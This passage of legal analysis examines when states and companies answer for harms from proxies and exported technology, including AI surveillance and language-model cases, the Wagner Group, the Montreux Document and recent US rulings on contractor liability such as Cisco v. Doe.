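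The International Court of Justice returned to its strict test in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, which concerned the murder of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men at Srebrenica in July 1995. Bosnia first argued that the Bosnian Serb army was really an organ of the Yugoslav state. The Court agreed that a group can count as an organ if it acts in "complete dependence" on a state, since states could otherwise hide behind groups that were independent only in name. But it found that the Bosnian Serbs had real, if limited, independence, because their leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy by 1995.

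Bosnia then argued that Belgrade had directed or controlled the massacre. Belgrade had paid some of the officers, but they took their orders from the Bosnian Serb leadership. A Dutch research institute and the CIA had studied the events and found no evidence that Belgrade's forces took part in the executions. Everything suggested that the Bosnian Serb army's staff had decided on the massacre.

The Court gave several reasons for rejecting overall control. The ICTY tried individuals and had no need to settle when states are responsible. The test might well be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but whether a state must answer for a particular crime is a separate question. And a state is responsible only for its own conduct, a principle that overall control would stretch "almost to breaking point". The judges also refused to apply a looser test for genocide. The rules of attribution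 do not change with the gravity of the wrong unless a special rule clearly provides for it, so the gravity of the harm caused by a company's AI product would not make it easier to attribute the company's acts to a state.

### Responsibility without attribution

A state can also be responsible for helping another state or for failing to act, even without proof that it controlled the wrongdoer. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for helping only if it knows the circumstances that make the other state's act wrongful and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The help must contribute significantly to the act but need not be essential.

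The text of Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the International Law Commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must have intended to facilitate the wrong. This matters for exports because a government that approves a sale of surveillance software usually wants to support an exporter or an ally. It may know of abuses without wanting them to happen.

Article 16 also covers only help from one state to another, so it does not apply when the foreign buyer is a private firm. The assisting state answers only for its own contribution, which may be small. Claims also face a procedural obstacle, because the International Court of Justice will not rule on one state's responsibility if it would first have to judge another state that is absent and has not consented. A claim against a home state over torture by the host country's police could fail for this reason alone.

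In *Bosnia v. Serbia* the judges treated complicity in genocide much like aid or assistance under Article 16, and they did not find Serbia responsible for it either. Serbia's aid had continued during the massacre, but Bosnia had not conclusively shown that the Serbian authorities knew of the decision to kill the men, which the killers carried out within days.

The Court nevertheless found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. Under the Genocide Convention, a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide once it knows, or should normally know, of a serious risk. How much it must do depends largely on its influence over the people involved. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other government, and it did nothing. The Court wrote that the Belgrade authorities' claim to have been powerless "hardly tallies with their known influence".

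A denial of control can become evidence that a state's leader foresaw the harm. The American general Wesley Clark testified that Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's president at the time of the massacre, told him that he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, not to do it, "but he didn't listen to me". Milošević denied saying this. The remark supports the claim that Belgrade did not control Mladić, but the judges used it as evidence that Milošević saw the danger.

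Serbia could not defend itself by arguing that any effort would have failed. But the judges awarded no compensation for the failure to prevent the massacre, because Bosnia had not shown that action by Serbia would have averted it. They also confined their ruling to the Genocide Convention and declined to say whether states have a general duty to prevent violations by others.

Due diligence is a state's broader duty to take reasonable steps to keep activity it can regulate from harming others. Its best-known source is the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment about mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel. The court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. In 2015 a UN group of government experts applied this idea to digital technology in a non-binding norm.

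Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a legal obligation. Most states that have published positions on international law in cyberspace consider it binding, according to Chatham House, as do the European Union and the African Union. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand deny that it is customary law. France and Switzerland accept that a breach can justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state may take to make another state comply. It is also unsettled whether the duty applies only when a state knows of the harm or also when it should have known.

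With AI products, the location of the activity also matters. A face-matching service that runs on servers in the home state fits the territorial rule fairly well, since activity in that state is causing harm elsewhere. The rule fits badly when a foreign police force installs the software on its own computers, because the home state could have regulated the company while it was writing the program but has no authority over the police station that uses it.

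Human rights treaties also require states to protect people from abuse by companies as well as officials. But a state generally owes this duty to people in its territory or under its jurisdiction, and someone misidentified by an exported camera system is usually in another country. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) take the cautious view that international human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, though it generally allows them to.

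In 2017, the UN committee that monitors the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights went further, concluding that states must take steps to prevent abuses abroad by companies they can control. The committee's interpretations carry weight but do not bind states, and the United States has never ratified that covenant. China has never ratified the companion covenant on civil and political rights, which protects privacy.

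### Four cases involving AI companies

Suppose a company sells a face-recognition system to a foreign police force, which uses it to find protesters and then tortures them. The home state does not answer for the sale merely because it owns shares in the company, even all of them. The sale would become the state's act only if the state used its votes or board seats to bring it about. The torture would still be the host country's act. Selling software is not unlawful in itself, so the claimant would also need a further rule, such as Article 16. The shares would matter more in a claim about due diligence, because they give the state influence over the company.

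Suppose that the home state's security services may legally demand any data the company collects abroad but have never done so. *Nicaragua* weighs strongly against attributing the company's acts to the state, since the judges wanted evidence that Washington had used its potential for control. Article 5 does not help the claimant either, because a duty to obey the state does not give the company public powers over anyone else.

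A state is responsible for the transfer once its agency demands the data, because the demand is the act of a state organ and the company hands over the files on the state's instructions. The claimant must still show that the transfer broke an obligation, such as a treaty duty to respect privacy. The main obstacle is proof, because such orders are often secret. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, Serbia refused to produce the full text of certain documents. The International Court of Justice did not grant Bosnia's requests for unedited copies, and it still required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. A claim about data might require less conclusive evidence, but the state that brought it would still bear the burden of proof.

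If the home state licenses the sale, the licence is the state's own act, since a ministry or another organ issues it. The sale itself remains the company's act, because the licence permits the sale but doesn't instruct the company to make it. The state could answer for the licensing decision under Article 16 if its officials knew what the police would do and, according to the commentary, meant to help them do it, an intention that few licensing files would prove.

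The state's legal risk grows over time. Officials who approve a first sale without knowing of any abuse are not complicit in that abuse. After credible reports of torture, the state will find it harder to defend renewing a licence or permitting software updates, because it is then helping knowingly. Where a duty to prevent applies, officials could breach it earlier, once they should have seen a serious risk.

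The clearest case for holding the home state responsible is an order to change a deployed model. Suppose a foreign electoral authority uses a company's language model to answer voters' questions, and the home government orders the company to make the model give one party's supporters the wrong polling date. Because the company acts on the government's instructions, its act is attributed to the state under Article 8, even if the company is entirely private and the government controls nothing else about it. Chatham House gives the similar example of a state that contracts a cybersecurity company to install malware. The order would probably also breach an international obligation, since several governments consider that manipulating a foreign vote by cyber means could violate the ban on intervening in another state's affairs.

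Side effects are harder to attribute to the state. If the change also made the model give wrong answers about who may vote, a court would ask whether that error was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. The International Court of Justice also requires the state to have given instructions for each operation in which a violation occurred, but a single update may shape millions of answers. The sensible reading treats the update as the operation and the answers it was meant to change as part of it. Courts have had no chance to test this reading, because no state has yet brought a standalone case over even an ordinary cyber operation to an international court.

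A request is less clearly an instruction if the company is free to refuse it. The US government made such a request when it asked Planet Labs and Vantor to withhold satellite images during the Iran war. Nothing suggests that withholding them was unlawful.

### Does the strict test reward distance?

Critics of the effective control test argue that governments can use it to work out how much distance from a proxy they need to avoid responsibility. A state can fund and equip a proxy and help set its aims without answering for its crimes, provided nobody can prove that the state directed the operation in which they occurred. Companies make this problem worse. The International Court of Justice devised the complete dependence test to catch groups that are independent only in name, but a company with its own engineers, investors and customers will almost never depend completely on a government.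 The most capable proxies are therefore also the ones a state can use with the least risk of being held responsible.

According to Chatham House, some scholars want to attribute hackers' acts to a state that has overall control over them, or even just "soft control", a lower threshold. They argue that the present criteria date from a time when proxies fought with guns and tanks that mostly only states could supply, whereas anyone can now buy cyber tools off the shelf.

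Defenders of a strict test argue that a looser one would make states answer for companies they do not run. Many governments subsidise, regulate and promote their technology industries. If such involvement made a company's acts the state's own, a cautious government might take closer control of its exporters, or forbid them to sell to any country with a poor human rights record. Closer control would also remove the independence that foreign buyers want.

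This reply works better against soft control than against overall control, which requires the state to help plan and supervise, not just provide money and equipment. Applying the overall control test would not change any of the four outcomes above. Shares, unused powers and licences would still not be enough, and the order to alter a model already meets the strict test. Overall control would matter if a government planned a company's expansion abroad, choosing its markets and customers, but took no part in the particular deployment that caused harm. The critics have a good case there, because a government that chose the customer can hardly call the sale a private matter for the company.

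Changing the rules would probably take years, and states that benefit when acts are hard to attribute would have no reason to agree. Chatham House suggests it may be more fruitful to hold states responsible for harbouring and inciting malicious actors. For AI exports, the equivalent would be to ask what the home state knew and could have done, as the judges did in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. This looks more promising than a new test of control, because shareholdings and licensing files may be good evidence of influence and knowledge even when they cannot prove control.

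The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, is among the states that deny that due diligence is binding customary international law. A state that breaches such a duty may face only a declaration that it did wrong. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, so the injured person's own government would have to bring the claim. If that government bought the system and used it against its own people, it has strong reason not to. The victims would then have to find a national court willing to hear a case against the company.

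## Private military companies: state backing denied, then admitted

The Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, is the best-known recent case of a state denying ties to a company and later admitting that it had funded the company. Wagner emerged in 2014, and in June 2017 the US Treasury sanctioned it for sending soldiers to fight alongside separatists in eastern Ukraine. Russian officials kept denying any tie to Wagner until June 2023. Governments have also spent two decades trying to divide responsibility for such companies among themselves, and the result could be a model for AI suppliers.

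### What the denials achieved

In February 2018 a force of about 500, including Wagner fighters, attacked an American special operations outpost in eastern Syria. The battle lasted four hours and caused hundreds of casualties. The Kremlin's spokesman said, "We don't have data about other Russians who could be in Syria." Atwell, Portzer and McCurdy (2021), in *Negotiating [Im]plausible Deniability*, argue that such answers kept the American public from staying angry, which allowed Washington to drop the matter. They contrast this with August 2020, when skirmishes with Russia's regular forces injured American soldiers in Syria and the United States sent more troops to the area the following month. Two incidents cannot prove this argument. American forces had also fought back hard in 2018, so the denial may have spared Russia wider retaliation, but it did not protect the Wagner fighters.

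Later in 2018 the same spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, claimed that Russia had no private military companies, according to the Lieber Institute's *Putin Admits to Funding the Wagner Group* (2023). The claim had some formal basis, because Russian law prohibits them. A UN report identified Russians among the foreign fighters in Libya, but President Vladimir Putin said that they did not represent Moscow or receive money from the state. In March 2021, responding to allegations of war crimes in the Central African Republic, Russia said that Russians working there "under private contracts" had no association with state bodies.

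Russia and Mali gave contradictory accounts of Wagner's role in Mali. In 2021 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Mali had approached a private company and that Moscow was not involved. Mali's military government said that it was hosting Russian state instructors and no private company. Each account suited the government that gave it, because Russia did not have to answer for the fighters and Mali did not have to admit hiring mercenaries. Mali reportedly paid Wagner $10 million a month.

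Malian soldiers and Wagner fighters carried out an operation in the town of Moura from 27 to 31 March 2022 (Johari 2026, *A new court case might hold Mali responsible for the mercenaries*). The UN human rights office later concluded that the forces had killed at least 500 people. Its report referred to "foreign military personnel" without naming Wagner.

Russia's denial that Wagner existed gave it a reason not to investigate the company's members, which closed off the most obvious route to justice for their victims. Members of Wagner killed a Syrian man, Mohammed Elismail, in 2017. His brother and three human rights organisations pursued the case in Russia, but the country's Investigative Committee never opened an investigation, according to FIDH's *Wagner in Syria* (2022).

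### Whether the admission changed Russia's legal position

Wagner's owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, denied any connection with the group until September 2022. On 23 and 24 June 2023 he led a brief mutiny against Russia's military leadership. On 27 June Putin told servicemen in the Kremlin that "the entire Wagner Group has been fully funded by the state". By his figures, reported in Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget*, the state paid Wagner 86.262 billion roubles (about $1 billion) in wages and bonuses between May 2022 and May 2023. It allocated another 110.179 billion for insurance. Prigozhin's company Concord also earned 80 billion roubles in a year from feeding the army, according to TASS's *Putin says Wagner group fully financed by Russian government*.

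Putin was trying to discredit Prigozhin, who had presented Wagner as independent. Jenny Maddocks, who teaches law at West Point, concluded in her Lieber Institute analysis that the speech strengthened the case against Russia without settling it. A court could treat Wagner as an organ of the Russian state only if it found that Wagner depended completely on Russia and acted under strict Russian control. Putin's figures began only in May 2022, eight years after Wagner appeared, and Wagner also had income from Prigozhin's businesses and from governments such as Mali's. The mutiny that prompted Putin's admission was also some of the best evidence against attributing Wagner's conduct to Russia, because it showed that Wagner could act against the Russian state.

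The other routes to attribution have similar gaps. A state answers for a company that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and fighting a war for Russia is a governmental task. But a company that Russian law forbids can hardly hold powers under that law, unless a court accepts the budget payments as a form of authorisation. Maddocks would prefer courts to accept informal authorisation too, since otherwise a state benefits from having hired the company illegally. Under the effective control test, Ukraine would still have to prove that Russian officials were commanding the Wagner fighters accused of killing civilians in Bucha when the killings took place, and evidence that Russia paid the fighters does not prove this. The overall control test would be easier to meet. Putin called Wagner's members patriots, but he did not adopt the group's abuses as Russia's own under Article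 11.

The admission probably matters more for duties that do not depend on attribution. The Geneva Conventions require every state to ensure respect for the laws of war, and Chatham House interprets this as including a duty not to encourage private groups to break them. A government that pays a group's wages has an obvious way to influence it, so after June 2023 Russia could no longer plausibly deny having one.

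The fighters' change of employer altered Russia's position more than the speech did. After Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August 2023, the defence ministry set up a force called Africa Corps to take over Wagner's African operations. The transfer was slow, and Wagner did not announce that it was leaving Mali until June 2025. Africa Corps stayed. As Maddocks explains, fighters who sign contracts with the ministry become part of the state, so everything they do in their official capacity counts as Russia's conduct from that date. Russia might reply that it had lent them to Mali, but under international law responsibility would shift to Mali only if Mali alone directed them. The contracts do not make Russia responsible for earlier conduct, including at Moura.

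Russia seems to have accepted this legal exposure because the mutiny had shown how dangerous an independent army could be. Working through someone else had probably also become less useful, since Mali's rulers were by then openly aligned with Moscow and did not need their Russian fighters to look private.

### Who has had to answer

Sanctions came first, because governments can impose them without proving attribution in court. The European Union sanctioned Wagner in December 2021, after the United States had done so, and Britain banned it as a terrorist organisation in September 2023. These measures can freeze assets and punish supporters, but they do not by themselves compensate victims.

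In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible for a pattern of violations in Ukraine, including violations over the shooting down of flight MH17, which killed 298 people. The case began with the arrival of pro-Russian armed groups in eastern Ukraine in 2014. The Moscow Times' *Top European Court Rules Russia Committed Rights Abuses in Ukraine* (2025) called the ruling largely symbolic because Russia had left the European human rights system in 2022. The court can still hear complaints about earlier events, so the Elismail family's June 2022 application could still proceed, though Russia is unlikely to pay if they win. The family argues in FIDH's *Wagner in Syria* that Russia had effective control of Wagner even if the group did not depend on it completely.

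The most direct case over Wagner's work in Africa is against Mali, whose government invited the company in. Three organisations sued Mali at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights on 20 April 2026. TRIAL International's *Landmark Case Filed Before African Court on Human and Peoples’ Rights* (2026) describes the suit as the first known attempt to hold a state liable for hiring a private military company and letting it operate on the state's soil. The court was due to take up the case at a session beginning in June, according to The Citizen's *African Court to examine Mali–mercenary abuse allegations*. The case was still pending when Johari wrote at the end of July.

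A case against Mali does not depend on the hardest question, which is what the Kremlin ordered. Mali's own soldiers took part in the operation at Moura, so Mali is responsible for their conduct whatever the judges decide about the Russians. Johari notes that responsibility is unclear under international law when a government hires a company and embeds it in its own operations. A ruling on that point would also matter to a police force that integrates a foreign company's AI system, and perhaps its engineers, into its daily work.

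Cases against the companies themselves are rare. DCAF's *How can the international community hold private military and security companies accountable?* (2026) attributes this to unclear jurisdiction, loopholes in national law and weak courts. DCAF is a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armies, police and security companies.

### The Montreux Document and the industry's code

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross began talks on private military companies in 2006, and 17 states adopted the Montreux Document in September 2008. It divides responsibility among the state that hires the company (the contracting state), the state where the company works (the territorial state), and the state where it is registered (the home state). If the company is mainly managed from another country, that country is the home state instead, so a company cannot change its home state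 just by registering elsewhere.

Each kind of state has duties under existing law, and the document adds good practices such as licensing and supervision. A state that delegates a task to a contractor keeps its own responsibilities. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Governments acknowledge duty to control private military and security companies*, it should not let contractors take part in combat and should ensure that courts can prosecute them for serious crimes.

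The Montreux Document creates no new obligations, and a state joins by sending Switzerland a diplomatic note of support. The founders included the United States, China, Britain, Iraq and Afghanistan. FDFA's *The Montreux Document*, a Swiss foreign ministry page, now lists 61 states and three international organisations as supporters. Russia is not among them and has never promised to follow the good practices, though the underlying law still binds it. Under the document's definitions, Russia was Wagner's home state and, in Ukraine, also its contracting state, while Mali was both contracting and territorial state. Although these roles were clear enough, Russia avoided them by denying that there was a company to regulate.

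Evidence on compliance is mostly discouraging. Scoop's *Calls for new international standards on private military* (2017) reports that UN experts studied the national laws of 60 countries and found "more regulatory gaps than good practices". Switzerland is a more encouraging example. It had no federal rules for private security companies when Aegis Defence Services, a British one, set up there, and the company's work conflicted with Swiss neutrality. The dispute helped to produce a law on security services abroad, according to FDFA's *The Montreux Document is more relevant today than it has been*. Switzerland acted because the company was on Swiss territory and the country's reputation was at stake.

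Companies have a separate International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers, from 2010. ICoCA, an association of companies, governments and civil society groups, oversees it. To be certified, a company must have an outside auditor check its management against a recognised industry standard and must give ICoCA further information about its human rights safeguards. ICoCA can suspend or expel members, but it has no power over companies that never join. Membership matters commercially when a large customer requires it, as the US State Department has done for some of its guard contracts, but Wagner's customers did not require it.

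### The UN draft

The UN Human Rights Council first set up a group of governments to consider international rules for private military companies in 2010. Russia voted for it, and Switzerland abstained. A successor group has been drafting a text since 2017, but its mandate leaves open whether the text will be binding. The group discussed a revised fifth draft from 27 to 30 April 2026. DCAF reports that some governments complained that parts of the draft conflicted with their national law or existing obligations, while others feared it would needlessly burden companies operating lawfully. Chatham House does not expect a binding agreement soon and doubts that Russia would join one.

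The draft's definition covers contractors that provide services in cyberspace as well as armed guards. In *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*, Privacy International asks for privacy safeguards because these companies increasingly use surveillance technology. A separate panel, the UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries, is preparing a report on the companies' role in developing and deploying technology, including AI systems and autonomous weapons, according to a call for evidence reproduced by Small Wars Journal (2026). The draft's definition might cover a firm that runs a surveillance system for an army but not one that sells the army general-purpose software.

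### Could the same division work for AI suppliers?

Some of these rules transfer easily to AI. If a police force buys a face-recognition system from abroad, its government is the contracting state and usually the territorial state as well, and the supplier's country is the home state. The rule about main management would help with AI companies that move their registration abroad while their executives stay behind. Governments could also refuse to buy from suppliers without independent certification, which is how the security industry's code gained its limited force.

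The territorial state's role is much harder to apply to AI. A government can refuse a guard a visa or a weapons permit, and it can arrest him after a shooting. An AI supplier may have no one in the country. Its model might run in a data centre in a third state, where the territorial state's police could not seize the machine or question the engineers. The Montreux Document has no category for that third state. The territorial state could block the service or cancel the contract, but it has little reason to do either if its own security agencies are the customer.

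Supplying a service remotely can make it easier for the home state to supervise. Russia could not easily supervise a Wagner patrol in central Mali, whereas a company that hosts its model at home can see requests arriving, keep records and cut off a customer. The home state could require all three as conditions of an export licence. These controls stop working once the customer installs the software on its own computers, and they fail completely for a model whose files anyone can download. Any division of duties would therefore have to depend on how the supplier delivers the system, a distinction that was never necessary in the rules for security contractors.

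Certification would also be less reliable for AI models than for security companies. An auditor's findings about how a security company recruits and trains its guards will hold for a while, but an AI supplier can change its model overnight. A certificate would therefore have to cover each significant update, or at least the supplier's procedure for testing updates.

Physical presence also helps victims identify who harmed them. People in Moura could see that foreigners were among the soldiers, and investigators could collect their accounts. Someone arrested after a false match may never learn that software had flagged them, let alone which company made it. The buyer and the supplier hold the records, and unless the contract or the law requires them to keep and disclose them, neither government has to deny anything, because the victim does not know whom to accuse.

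## Suing a government contractor in American courts

A victim who finds out which company made the system can try to sue it in its home country, which for many leading AI suppliers is the United States. The suit would usually be a tort claim, which seeks damages for a civil wrong such as negligence or battery. Most American tort law comes from individual states such as California. The federal government has sovereign immunity, so nobody can sue it without its consent. Its contractors do not share that immunity, but they have two defences that both depend on whether the government made the decision that caused the harm.

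### Two defences: Yearsley and Boyle

The older defence comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Company* (1940). A contractor had built dikes in the Missouri River for the federal government to improve navigation, and the redirected river washed away almost 100 acres of the Yearsleys' farm, as the planners expected. The Supreme Court held that the contractor owed the family nothing, because it had done only what the government "authorized and directed". Justice Elena Kagan explained the limits of this protection in *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026). A contractor loses it if it exceeds its authority or if the government had no lawful power to grant that authority. The government had a legal right to flood the Yearsleys' land, so it could delegate that right.

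The second defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corporation* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash in a training exercise. His father argued that state law required an escape hatch that opened inwards. The military's contract required one that opened outwards, so the manufacturer could not satisfy both. Federal interests displace state tort law in such a conflict, a result lawyers call preemption. Justice Clarence Thomas restated the test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The defence applies if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers involved.

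Many products fail this test. If the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity and leaves the construction to the manufacturer, the manufacturer can meet the contract's terms and still add a safety feature that state law requires. The two duties don't conflict, so state law applies. The same is generally true when the government buys a stock model.

### Contractors that went beyond their orders

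GEO Group runs a private immigration detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, under a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). GEO made detainees clean the common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them $1 a day for other work such as cooking and laundry. Alejandro Menocal, a detainee there in 2014, sued GEO on behalf of the detainees, alleging forced labour and unjust enrichment. GEO argued that ICE had authorised and directed both policies. The trial judge found no instruction in the contract to adopt either one.

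GEO appealed before any trial, claiming "derivative sovereign immunity", a share in the government's freedom from suit. On 25 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim, and no justice disagreed with the result. Kagan reasoned that *Yearsley* provides a defence to liability rather than an immunity, because it protects a contractor only if it acted lawfully, while an immunity protects even a defendant who broke the law. A contractor that loses on this defence must therefore normally go through a trial before it can appeal. The federal government supported Menocal on this point. GEO now faces two groups of claimants totalling about 60,000 detainees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* (2026).

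The law professor Ronald Mann (2026), in *Court rejects ICE contractor’s right to immediate appeal*, doubts that the ruling will change much about when litigants can appeal. But it makes a failed defence more damaging for a company that prefers to keep its government work quiet, because each side must hand over relevant evidence before trial, and the company has no right to appeal first. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in its *Supreme Court Edition* (2026), expects more disputes during this exchange of evidence over what the government told the contractor to do.

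Two months later the Court decided what happens when a military contractor ignores its instructions in a war zone. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of the engineering company Fluor, set off a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, had stopped to question Nayeb and suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army had required Fluor to hire Afghans, and it had approved Nayeb despite knowing he had been involved with the Taliban. But its investigators put most of the blame on Fluor. The company was supposed to keep Nayeb in constant view outside the work site, but it lost track of him for nearly an hour on the day of the attack. It had also let him borrow tools that his job did not require, and he used them to build the bomb.

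Hencely sued for negligence under South Carolina law. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that federal law barred suits over combat activities under military command, even if the contractor had violated its orders. On 22 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that decision by 6 votes to 3. Thomas compared Fluor's contract to the one for the air conditioner, because the Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans but had not told it to leave them unsupervised. The Pentagon had also warned contractors in 2008 not to expect to escape liability for their own actions by invoking American sovereignty.

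Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Fluor will probably defend itself by blaming the Army for approving Nayeb, and that a civilian court would then have to judge how the military weighed risks in a war. Thomas answered that the Fourth Circuit itself had thought it could resolve the claims without second-guessing military judgments. That view may prove optimistic once Fluor presents its case. Congress could still give contractors the broader protection, as it did for those who carried out atomic weapons tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026).

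### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Hencely, an American soldier, sued under ordinary state law. Foreigners abused abroad had for decades relied on a different law, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear a foreigner's suit over a tort "committed in violation of the law of nations". Litigants rarely used it until 1980, when an appeals court allowed a suit over torture in Paraguay. The statute gives courts jurisdiction but doesn't define the claims foreigners can bring. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court allowed judges to recognise a few new kinds of claim under it, provided the international rule was precise and widely accepted and creating the claim would be prudent.

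In 2011 a group of Falun Gong practitioners sued the American network equipment maker Cisco under this statute. China's Communist Party had banned the spiritual movement in 1999 and begun a violent campaign against it. According to the allegations recounted in Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the party wanted a nationwide surveillance system, the Golden Shield, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it, so the party invited American companies to submit designs. Cisco's chief executive allegedly met China's president and supported the project's aims. Company files allegedly called practitioners "viruses", and brochures at Chinese trade shows allegedly advertised Cisco's technology as useful for the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against them.

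According to the complaint, Cisco engineers working in the United States built a system that recognised patterns in Falun Gong members' internet use and identified individuals. The company later added video surveillance that worked with facial recognition. Scheffer (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, quotes a court brief alleging that police officers referred to information from the Golden Shield while they beat one woman with an electric baton. According to the brief, officers also confronted another plaintiff under torture with his emails and a website he had created anonymously. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs.

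Cisco denies the allegations but won without having to disprove them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026), the company argued that the statute covers only the few offences Congress had in mind in 1789 and that Congress had never authorised suits for aiding and abetting. The US government supported Cisco in court, although it had for years condemned the persecution of Falun Gong.

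On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cisco by 6 votes to 3. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion ended judges' power, recognised in *Sosa*, to create new claims under the statute. She gave two reasons. The first was foreign policy, because even a suit against an American company generally requires judges to examine atrocities that foreign officials allegedly committed. The second was that only Congress should decide who may sue. Under the Court's recent cases, judges may not create a new kind of claim if there is even one sound reason to think Congress might not want it, and Barrett thought there would always be such a reason under this statute. She left in place only claims matching three offences that the English jurist William Blackstone had listed in 1769: piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors and violations of safe conduct.

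Sotomayor answered the foreign policy argument by pointing out that Congress and successive administrations had publicly accused China of torturing Falun Gong members, so a court hearing the same accusation would be unlikely to shock Beijing. China was not a defendant and had not objected, though it had objected in an earlier suit. Refusing to hear victims' claims can also damage relations, and the Philippines and Papua New Guinea had urged American courts to let such suits proceed.

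These replies are persuasive about Cisco, but they do not answer Barrett's argument about Congress, which applies whatever the diplomatic consequences. Sotomayor responded to that argument by pointing out that in 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, thought the statute allowed suits against Americans who had abducted enslaved people from Spanish and French territory, which none of Blackstone's three offences covers. She also asked why judges may keep three unwritten claims but never add a fourth. Barrett answered that *Sosa* had assumed the three existed and the Court saw no need to revisit them. That explains why she stopped at three, but it is a weaker justification for doing so.

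One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which makes an individual who "subjects" someone to torture liable for damages. Barrett read "subjects" as requiring a causal link between torturer and victim, so people who merely assist are not liable, though someone who orders torture can be. Sotomayor objected that on this reading a person could equip a torture chamber without being liable under the Act. She was alone on this point, as Justices Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the majority's result.

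### A verdict won and lost: Al Shimari v. CACI

The ruling soon undid a rare courtroom victory over a military contractor. Between October and December 2003, interrogators from the Virginia company CACI and members of the US military abused detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026) lists sexual assault, forced nudity, attacks by dogs and prolonged stress positions. Former detainees sued CACI in 2008, and two of their original 20 claims reached trial. Both were brought under the Alien Tort Statute, one for conspiracy to commit torture and the other for conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment.

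The three remaining plaintiffs were a school principal, a fruit vendor and a journalist, according to *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement by the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represented them. The first jury could not reach a verdict in April 2024. In November a second jury awarded each man $3 million in compensatory damages and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million.

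CACI appealed on many grounds, including derivative immunity as a military contractor, but on 12 March 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one. According to Just Security, the court rejected the immunity defence because CACI had never argued that the government authorised the specific acts at issue. The court also held that the United States was immune, so CACI could not make the government reimburse it. Such claims normally fail when the abuse happened abroad, but the court allowed this one because it found that the United States had controlled Abu Ghraib at the time and that CACI had hired its staff and attempted a cover-up on American soil.

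CACI petitioned for a rehearing while the Cisco case was pending. After the Supreme Court's decision, the Iraqis argued that their claims still qualified because they resembled piracy. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) summarises their argument that CACI had pursued profit through cruelty, without a sovereign's authorisation, in a place no foreign sovereign controlled. On 28 August the Fourth Circuit threw out the verdict. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, who had dissented in March, answered in a concurring opinion that piracy means robbery at sea (*Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated*, 2026).

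The judges held that the law no longer recognised the claim, and did not find fault with the evidence. The verdict might have survived if the Supreme Court had ruled only on aiding and abetting, because the Abu Ghraib claims were for conspiracy. But Barrett's opinion covered every modern human rights claim under the statute.

### What foreign victims can still claim

The law firm Arnold & Porter, which advises companies, concludes in *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) that the Cisco ruling effectively ends modern suits under the Alien Tort Statute. Madeline Batt, writing from the plaintiffs' side for Tech Justice Law, similarly says in *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse* (2026) that the ruling all but eliminated both federal routes to holding technology companies liable. Both routes were already limited. By 2022, foreigners had filed only about 300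 suits under the Alien Tort Statute in more than two centuries, and 52 had succeeded, according to a study that Sotomayor cited. Few plaintiffs had won a final judgment, Barrett noted, but many more had obtained large settlements, so much of what victims have lost is bargaining power.

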